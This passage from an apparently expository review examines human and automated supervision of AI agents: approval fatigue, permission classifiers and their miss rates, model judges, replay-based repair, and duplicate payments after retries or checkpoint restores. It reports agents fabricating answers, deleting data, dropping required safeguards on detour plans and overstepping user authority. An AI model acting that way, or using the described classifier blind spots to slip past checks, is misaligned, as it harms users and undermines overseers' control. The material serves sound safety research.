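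The researchers wrote these summaries by hand and followed the agent's record even where it was false. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, they marked it as met in the specification. A reader could then discover the mistake only from the screenshots or another source.

The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions. It reports effects as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Participants found errors faster with the new interface ($g=-0.65$), but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve ($g=0.18$). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right ($g=0.85$). An interface like this could help a supervisor intervene sooner, but it may also come with more misplaced trust.

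### Approval gates and approval fatigue

Users make a much quicker judgement at an approval gate, often about a single command. They may answer dozens of approval requests a day and eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem researchers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. If almost every command is harmless, even a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve almost every command, so the 97% does not by itself prove carelessness. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they catch.

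Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

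People working on their own projects may catch more, because the testers had none of their own code at risk. The decline within sessions could partly reflect differences between people, since someone who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic classifier. Even so, the testers missed more than six in seven plainly dangerous commands, which is poor performance for a check meant mainly to stop them.

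Many users also set up the tool so that some approval prompts never appear. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For 43% of users, that rule covered a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any instruction. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In those cases, supervision can fail however attentive the user is, because nobody sees the action in advance.

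### One harmful action among 200 requests

Suppose an agent requests 200 actions in a session and one is harmful. One reviewer has to approve all 200. Another sees only the ten that are irreversible, and the rest run without approval. The table shows each reviewer's chance of stopping the harmful action at different levels of attention, where attention is the chance that the reviewer refuses the harmful action when asked to approve it.

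| Requests reviewed | Attention | Harmful action is irreversible | Harmful action is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 17% for the first 50, then 5% | 8% | 8% |
| All 200 | 50% throughout | 50% | 50% |
| All 200 | 90% throughout | 90% | 90% |
| Only ten | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| Only ten | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Only ten | 90% | 90% | 0% |

The first row uses the rates from Anthropic's testers and assumes that the harmful request is equally likely to appear anywhere in the session:

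$$\frac{50\times 0.17+150\times 0.05}{200}=0.08.$$

At the same level of attention, reviewing fewer actions never catches more harm. It helps only if the reviewer pays more attention to the requests that remain. Let $q$ be the chance that the harmful action is among the ten, $a_{10}$ the reviewer's attention when they see ten requests, and $a_{200}$ their average attention when they see all 200. The shorter list is better when

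$$q\,a_{10}>a_{200}.$$

With attention of 17% on the short list and 8% on the long one, this requires $q$ to be above 47%. If the short list raised attention to 50%, $q$ would only need to be above 16%.

A reviewer with 50 minutes has 15 seconds for each of 200 requests, or five minutes for each of ten. Five minutes is enough to open a file or look up a recipient, but more time does not guarantee that the reviewer will catch a failure. Participants in the programming study who left a silent defect in place had spent nearly six minutes on the task. The shorter list also reduces needless interruptions. A reviewer who wrongly refuses 1% of harmless actions would refuse about two in the list of 200 and, on average, about 0.1 in the list of ten.

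Ten irreversible actions in 200 may be more than most agents take. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls from customers' software as irreversible, or one to two in 200.

The short list still depends on someone correctly identifying those actions, and a reversible action can set up an irreversible one. In the Alex Turner run, for example, if only irreversible actions had needed approval, the account change would have gone through and the reviewer would have seen only the message that followed.

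### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Claude Code users tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic looked at interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The approval figures count sessions instead of turns.

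In Anthropic's interpretation, new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The Decoder was more sceptical and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

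The increase could also disappear if Anthropic counted interruptions per action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new user's turns contain 10 actions and an experienced user's contain 20. Interrupting 5% of the new user's turns would mean one interruption per 200 actions, and interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns would mean one per 222. The experienced user would then interrupt slightly less often over the same number of actions.

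Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may have worked differently from the start, in which case experience would explain less of the change.

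In customers' own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes mistakenly labeled calls as having human involvement. Greater trust may not explain all of the drop for complex tasks, since approving every step becomes less practical as a task grows longer.

### Whether agents weaken their supervisors

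Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, take a much darker view of the move away from active involvement. They argue that current agents wear down the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument has four parts:

- **Supervision during a run is necessary.** Developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, and a review of the final output misses some errors.
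- **Current designs make it hard.** Users must pursue their own goal while they judge a rapid stream of plans, tool calls and explanations. Repeated approval requests encourage quick, habitual answers.
- **Skills fade with disuse.** People who delegate the work get less practice at it and know less about its current state. They are then least prepared to take over when the agent fails, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation.
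- **Training could make the problem worse.** If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired user's approvals may teach later models to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries. Those summaries would invite more careless approvals.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, which fits the claim about habitual answers. The claim about lost skills relies mainly on research into other uses of AI and older forms of automation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more defects, so losing programming skill would plausibly matter, but they did not measure whether using agents erodes that skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and give no measurements from a deployed agent.

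They also reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. They say better explanations may not solve the problem either, because explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives this last point some support, since participants who missed errors with the new interface were more confident.

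*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that supervision weakens in real work. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's history to 36.8% in the later half. When all the reviews were pooled and divided into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth than in the first. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

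Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency does not explain the rise. Smaller pull requests do not explain it either, because the typical size of the agents' pull requests did not shrink. Yu, Jia and colleagues think habituation fits best, since reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents should have kept inspecting the code as closely. That inference is weak, because reviewers often comment to point out problems and would have less to comment on if the code improved. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds that reviewers' writing style also changes over time in the same data and proposes this as an early warning of habituation, but better code could also change what reviewers write.

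The review data also include each reviewer's experience and the calendar date, and experience predicted approval much better than the date did. This is evidence that steady improvement in all agents is not the whole explanation. People may still have learned to give agents clearer instructions, which would improve the code as reviewers gained experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the agents' code quality over time.

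This dispute lacks a measure of the share of harmful actions that supervisors stop. Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring it by planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's work. Anthropic did something similar with its testers, but only once per person. A longer study could place simulated harmful actions at random points in real users' sessions and follow the same people for months, while holding the agent's quality constant.

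If experienced users have moved to targeted interruption, they should stop at least as many planted actions in time as they did before, even though they approve fewer steps. If they have become habituated, their catch rate should fall. Researchers would also need to randomly assign users either to approve each step or to monitor the run, since careful people may prefer one arrangement. To detect a loss of skill, they could regularly ask participants to find errors without an agent's help and compare their results with those of people who do not use agents.

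The most useful record for code review would be a count of the defects found later in approved code. If that count stayed flat or fell while reviewers commented less often, this would suggest that their lighter review reflected justified trust. Planting errors for reviewers to find would give an answer sooner, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

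## What automated monitors catch and miss

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, while its automatic classifier kept blocking the same commands at a steady rate. Software can check the hundredth action as closely as the first. It can still miss a failure if it lacks the right evidence, misreads the evidence it has or responds too late.

Automated checks differ mainly in the information they have:

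| Check | What it can use | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reviews its own work | Everything in its context, including evidence it has ignored | A view that does not depend on its own false premises |
| Code checks the result | Exact comparisons with tool outputs, tests or file changes | Any knowledge of what the user wanted beyond its rules |
| A separate model watches the run | The user's request and whatever part of the run its designer shows it | Facts that no tool returned |

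A separate model may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if developers trained both in similar ways.

### Agents reviewing their own work

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs of software, terminal and biology tasks. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent ever acknowledged it. In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. Agents that noticed usually did so because the environment had returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught their own mistake in about one run in seven. The researchers call these findings directional because the samples behind them are small.

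Noticing a mistake also did not guarantee that an agent would fix it. In software tasks, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests showed where the problem was. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues think differences in feedback explain the gap, though the terminal tasks may simply have been harder.

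Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested agents using YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. In each of 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that contained hidden code to delete or overwrite a file.

The agent undid changes in 66 runs, and three of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Self-review therefore worked well when the agent acted on the summary, but the agent failed to act in about a third of the runs. When Wu and colleagues instead had a separate model judge the changes before they became permanent, the share of harmful runs in the same harness fell from 35.3% to 6.9%.

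### Checking an answer with code

Kaynar and colleagues built a Monitor that combines a separate model with code. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than any of the agents. Once an error had appeared in a run, it reviewed every further step and could send the agent up to five corrections. The final answer then went through a series of checks. With the half-read revenue table, in which the agent received three rows that add up to $32,000, they work like this:

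1. **Grounding.** Code picks out the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. It rejects the answer if none of them appears there, as with an invented total of $50,000.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, such as "I saved the total to a file", the Monitor asks the agent to state its result and then checks that.
3. **Recomputing.** For a sum, average or count, code repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved. It would reject a total of $33,000. This check runs before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
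4. **Checking for drift.** A model judges whether the answer addresses a different question, for example by giving the average revenue instead of the total.

The Monitor sends a rejected answer back with an instruction, and the agent can revise it once. The final answer can therefore still be correct even if the Monitor mistakenly rejects a correct one.

An early version of the Monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no correct answer to compare with, so it could not verify its judgments. Code can check the narrower question of whether a number matches the tool outputs.

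| Outcome of faulted runs | No Monitor | Without the drift check | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

This is one of the few experiments that ran the same agents on the same tasks and faults with and without supervision. Under supervision, the two Llama models gained most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% for the smaller model and from 33% to 55% for the larger. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The recomputing check may have contributed to that drop, because it misread some tasks that required a converted total and rejected correct answers.

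The gains come from more than detection. Unlike the unmonitored agents, the supervising model had a list of recovery strategies for the kinds of fault that the researchers injected, such as retrying a timeout once or twice and looking for another source after a denied permission. Kaynar and colleagues did not test the step-by-step advice and the final checks separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Their request for honesty cut fabrication about as much as the Monitor did without its drift check, but only the Monitor also produced more correct answers.

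The Monitor was weakest when the agent silently took in partial data. In the revenue example, the recomputing check adds the same three rows as the agent and also gets $32,000, so the answer passes as grounded. None of the four checks fetches new data, such as a row count, that could reveal missing rows. The supervising model rarely helped either, because it started only after an error, and truncated data doesn't cause one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

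Tests of the final result can miss harm an agent does while completing its task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space, deleted the largest folder it could find and finished its task. The folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the test still scored the run as solved. Across their runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. A simple search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of the 65.

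### Models that judge whole runs

A model that reads the run could notice the deleted folder, so Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges on 1,423 runs, asking them to decide whether each run contained a mistake and, if so, to name the first one. The best judge found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Judges often came close; GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps of the first mistake in about half of the failed runs in each group.

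The judges found it easier to decide whether a run had failed at all, but they also wrongly flagged many successful runs as failures. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the reported precision, recall and run counts.

| Judge | Tasks | Failed runs flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 82% | 55% |
| | Terminal | 98% | 80% |
| | Biology | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 71% | 48% |
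| | Terminal | 97% | 70% |
| | Biology | 82% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 32% | 17% |
| | Terminal | 92% | 51% |
| | Biology | 58% | 0% |

Rahman and colleagues score the judges by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best scores were 69.9% for software tasks and 88.2% for terminal tasks. A rule that flags every run would score almost as well, at about 68% and 86%, because half of the software runs and three quarters of the terminal runs had failed. The judges clearly beat that rule only on the much shorter biology runs, where the best score was 80% against the rule's 54%.

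False alarms matter even more when failures are rare. If one run in 20 failed and GPT-5.5 had the same error rates as on the software tasks, only about 7% of the runs it flagged would be actual failures. A person who had to investigate every alarm would probably soon start to ignore them.

Training on labelled mistakes seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to label each step as correct or incorrect, and report that it locates first mistakes better than the much larger judges. Most steps are correct, and a model rewarded for the average of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps could score 50% by approving everything. They instead multiplied the two accuracies, so a model that approves everything or rejects everything scores zero on a failed run.

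Using Scout to choose the best of several finished attempts at each task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. The larger gain came in the domain that supplied most of Scout's training runs. This method works when each attempt runs in its own disposable environment, but rejecting an attempt cannot undo its effects outside that environment, such as an email it has sent.

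### Replaying a run with one action changed

Labels are an imperfect way to score a judge, because a run may have several places where a different action would have saved it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, instead test whether the judge's proposed correction works. Their agents handle refunds, cancelled orders, customer emails and inventory in a simulated online shop. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The test then has three parts:

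1. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step. It does this by repeating all the earlier actions and confirming that every result is identical.
2. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone. It repeats this five times.
3. It does the same with the agent's original action, again five times.

If $Y_j(t,a)$ is 1 when the $j$th continuation from step $t$ with action $a$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score for replacing the original action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

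$$\hat{\rho}(t,a')=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t).$$

Canale and Soulis call this causal repair and report it in percentage points. The subtraction is needed because agents sometimes recover without help. When the researchers restarted failed runs from random steps and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In one failed run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an email that did not meet the requirements. Nine of the 13 models tested chose to replace that email. Seven of the replacements succeeded in all five continuations and two succeeded in four. The original email succeeded in one, so the replacements scored +80 and +60, respectively. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. Its correction never succeeded, while repeating the original refund succeeded three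 times out of five, so the correction scored −60.

Across 62 failures, the models' average scores ranged from +32.3 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for Grok 4.7. No two models' scores differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment does show that a single well-chosen action can often rescue a failed run, which Wang and colleagues could only estimate with their control table.

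### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could let the action through or replace it. It could intervene once per run, and it did not know whether the run would fail. The test used the same 62 failures and 25 successful runs, and deducted five points for every intervention.

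| Supervisor | Effect on failing runs | Failing runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

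The net score averages the effects over all 87 runs and subtracts the charges. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 30.6 points on the failing runs, had no effect on the good ones and intervened 65 times:

$$\frac{62\times 30.6+25\times 0-65\times 5}{87}\approx 18.1.$$

Every supervisor interrupted nearly all the failing runs, so they differed mostly in whether their interventions worked. False alarms did little harm beyond the charge, because the agent usually still completed the task. They could do far more harm where a wrong replacement action cannot be corrected.

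Most surprisingly, Sol was the weakest of the five live supervisors, but when it explained the same 62 failures afterwards, its corrections were worth +45.2 points, close to the top of the ranking. The paired difference between the two roles was 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 23). The other three models tested in both roles showed no significant difference.

Canale and Soulis traced much of the contrast to when and how Sol intervened. In 81% of the failing runs, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the pending action. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48%. Sol also intervened early, on average less than a third of the way through the run. An agent that reads the right policy then can still apply it wrongly later, when the supervisor has already used its only intervention.

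The restriction to irreversible actions probably does not explain the gap, since 90% of Sol's after-the-fact corrections were at steps where it could also have intervened live. However, the live supervisor had to decide without seeing the later steps or being told that the run would fail.

In the experiment, 18 of the 25 good runs came from Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest agent, while all the failures came from weaker ones. A supervisor could therefore have scored well just by recognising Qwen's style. If so, it should have raised more false alarms on the weaker agents' successes than on Qwen's. The researchers added more successful runs from the weaker agents and found the opposite, with false alarms on 8% of those runs and 18% of Qwen's.

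The results come from one simulated shop, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from the stronger Qwen, it passed 92% of the tasks and they found no failure consistent enough to use. It is therefore still unknown whether supervisors can rescue strong agents, whose mistakes may be subtler. The experiment is good evidence against choosing a model to prevent failures based on how well it explains them.

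### Classifiers that decide on permission requests

Unlike these supervisors, Claude Code's auto mode only decides whether an action may run and does not propose a better one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), file reads run without a classifier check, as do edits inside the project folder. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

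The harness removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they cannot persuade it to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. Removing the user's messages as well made the classifier miss fewer dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

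The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter with instructions to err on the side of blocking looks at each action, and a slower stage with written reasoning reviews whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured both on harmless calls from its own employees, on real actions in which an agent had overstepped its authority, and on synthetic attempts to send private data outside:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000) | Overstepping actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
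|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In a session of 200 harmless calls, the quick filter alone would wrongly block about 17, and both stages together would block about one. However, the two stages together miss more dangerous actions than the filter alone. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate on similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

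In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, an action related to the request but not authorised by it.

A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness hands the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is there.

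In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands Anthropic had shown to testers, who let most of them through. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding an inattentive reviewer behind it would have caught very few more. The classifier missed a smaller share of the test commands than of the 52 real actions, possibly because the test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the difficulty with the real actions was usually judging consent.

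Giving the classifier more context also helped. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then added details such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement partly carried over to attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

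Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the classifier independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, deliberately using requests that left the target or permitted scope unclear. They found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because file edits can do harm without reaching the classifier. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites external testing in which the miss rate was as high as 81% and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. A benchmark of ambiguous requests is weak evidence of the miss rate in ordinary use, but it does show where the classifier is weak.

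### What a command does when it runs

A classifier that reads only the conversation and a command cannot always tell what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions a project's build file lists under "clean", which may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Wu and colleagues built an approver called Caper. It runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access and records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

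The researchers paired each of their 102 dangerous tasks with a safe version to test whether the approver could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. The safe version had the same request and command, but the tool's hidden code was harmless.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | |
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
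| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the approver prevented harm mostly by rejecting safe and dangerous commands alike. Giving it a prediction made it reject dangerous commands more often but did not help it recognise safe ones. Claude Code's auto mode, which Wu and colleagues ran with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, was too permissive. It blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

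An approver that saw only the command and its observed effects did best, with harm in 1.0% of tasks and no safe twins blocked. That fits Anthropic's finding that a shorter transcript can improve a classifier's decisions. But the hidden harm in these tasks was always a deleted or overwritten file, which is easy to recognise without knowing the request. Seeing the observed effects also cut a weaker approver's false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

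Wu and colleagues designed these tasks around hidden effects, where Caper has the greatest advantage. On SABER, a more varied set of 682 tasks by other researchers, the harm rate was 19.7% without an approver, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. Caper is also limited when actions are irreversible. For example, it can detect that a command tried to contact a payment service, but it cannot let the payment go through to find out what would happen.

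## What retrying, restoring and stopping can repair

Caper can discard a harmful change because it first tries each command in a copy of the workspace. Most agents work directly on real files and services, so someone has to deal with a failure after it has begun. The agent or its supervisor can respond in six ways:

| Response | What it can repair | What it can leave wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A request that never took effect | A second payment or message, if the first request did take effect |
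| Change the plan | A route that no longer works | The false belief behind the old plan, or a protection that the new route lacks |
| Restore a checkpoint | The agent's context and saved files | Outside effects, and any mistake that the checkpoint already contains |
| Compensate | Part of an outside effect, such as an account balance | Fees, delays and messages that people have already read |
| Hand over to a person | Missing knowledge or authority | All existing damage, until the person acts |
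| Stop | Nothing, but it prevents further actions | Unfinished work and requests still in progress |

### Retrying a request that may have worked

When an agent's payment request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. The network may have lost the request, or only the bank's confirmation. If the agent retries, it may pay twice, and if it gives up, the bill may stay unpaid.

Engineers usually solve this with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. A service that receives the same key twice returns the first result instead of repeating the action.

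Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work, most of which did not accept keys. The six strongest models usually checked whether a request had worked before they sent it again. How well this prevented duplicates depended on what had happened to the original request:

| What happened to the original request | Runs with a duplicate |
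|---|---|
| It worked, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It worked, but the service returned an error | 8% |
| It was still in progress and worked later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Checking fails for requests still in progress because there is nothing to find yet. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose an agent always finishes a task within time $T$ after the timeout, and resends the request if it finds no effect. Let $\delta$ be the time until the original request takes effect and $\lambda$ the delay before that effect becomes visible. If

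$$\delta > T+\lambda,$$

everything the agent can observe before it resends is the same as if the network had lost the request. The agent therefore resends it, and the action happens twice.

Waiting longer before resending solves the problem only if someone knows the longest possible delay. Li tried delays of 40 seconds to two hours. A harness that allowed the original request an hour before resending completed every action exactly once in 84% of runs, which took about 50 simulated minutes each. When every service accepted keys and the harness attached them, 94% of runs succeeded, in an average of 1.5 minutes.

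When Li changed the services so that all of them accepted keys, agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. But with a harness that automatically retried every timeout, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness resent requests before the model could check anything. Retrying a call that only reads data doesn't carry this risk.

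### New plans that drop a protection

An agent may instead look for another way to do the task. The new plan may be based on the same false belief as the old one, as it often was in the runs Wang and colleagues studied, or it may lack a safeguard the old plan had.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that required a protection, such as a backup before an edit or a scan before an upload. When faults targeted these protections, 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally (16.5%) dropped a required protection while pursuing the task, compared with 9 of 247 (3.6%) when faults were random. Part of the gap arises because agents in the two groups met faults at different rates.

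The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 runs, so a reviewer who looked only at the result would have missed the problem. About a third of the runs without an injected fault also lacked a protection, so recovery was not the only cause.

In a separate experiment with four models, Ma and colleagues added a gate that blocks an action unless its protections are in place, whichever route the agent takes. They counted 97 losses of protection without the gate and none with it. A gate that covers every route should produce this result, but a real system may have routes that bypass it.

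Blocking alone left some tasks unfinished. Agents did better when the gate also gave them guidance on what was missing and how to get it. When working protections were unavailable at first, DeepSeek Flash completed the task safely in 28 of 36 runs with blocking alone and in all 35 runs with guidance. GPT-4o mini improved from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, while the other two models gained less.

### Restoring an agent that has already paid

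Restoring a checkpoint removes whatever entered the agent's context after that checkpoint. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough to repair 35 of their 95 failed runs, but in 92 of those runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that make payments.

Checkpoints also differ in what they save. According to *Planarian* (2026), the tool AgentFS saves only the agent's file system, while CRIU saves the memory and open files of running programs. Neither tool can reverse a bank payment.

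Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice, INV-204, for $1,200:

1. The agent reads the invoice and confirms that it is unpaid. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference number, A17, and sends the payment. The bank transfers $1,200.
3. The confirmation gets lost and the agent's program crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint. The agent's context again shows an unpaid invoice and no trace of the payment.
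5. The agent sends the payment with a new reference number, K52. The bank has no record of K52, so it transfers another $1,200.

The supplier now has $2,400, and each transfer looks normal in the bank's records. The bank blocks duplicates by reference number, but only if the sender repeats the same number. An ordinary program can be written to do that, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. The new request can differ even at settings meant to remove randomness, because of small rounding differences in the hardware.

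In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. They also collected reports of related problems, such as repeated emails and charges, from 12 agent frameworks.

A restore can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. If a manager approves one deletion with a single-use code, the restored agent has the code again but no record of using it. In both trials by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, a service that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept its own list of used codes rejected it.

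### A payment record outside the model

The harness can prevent the second payment if it keeps a log that stays unchanged when the agent goes back to a checkpoint. The same invoice would then go like this:

1. The agent asks to pay INV-204. Before sending anything, the harness logs the invoice number, payee and amount, generates a key and marks the payment "pending".
2. The harness sends the payment with that key. The bank transfers $1,200 and stores the key with the result, but the confirmation gets lost.
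3. The agent's program crashes. The harness restores the agent and leaves the log alone.
4. The agent asks to pay INV-204 again and supplies a new reference number. The harness finds the pending entry, ignores the new number and resends the payment with the original key.
5. The bank recognises the key and returns the first result. The harness marks the payment "paid" and tells the agent.

The supplier receives $1,200 once. If the confirmation had reached the harness before the crash, the harness could have answered the agent's second request from the log without contacting the bank.

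Li recommends this use of one fixed key for each intended action, and the experiments support it. When the original request was still in progress, none of the 432 retries that reused its key caused a duplicate. But 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key caused one, as did both retries for which the agent generated a new key.

The bank also has to store the key properly. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a fix in which the service records the key, the cost and the result in a single step. If it saved them separately, a crash between the saves could leave a charge without a key. The paper also finds that one protocol, ACP, requires a key for checkout changes through its ordinary web interface but leaves it optional in the version for agents' tool calls.

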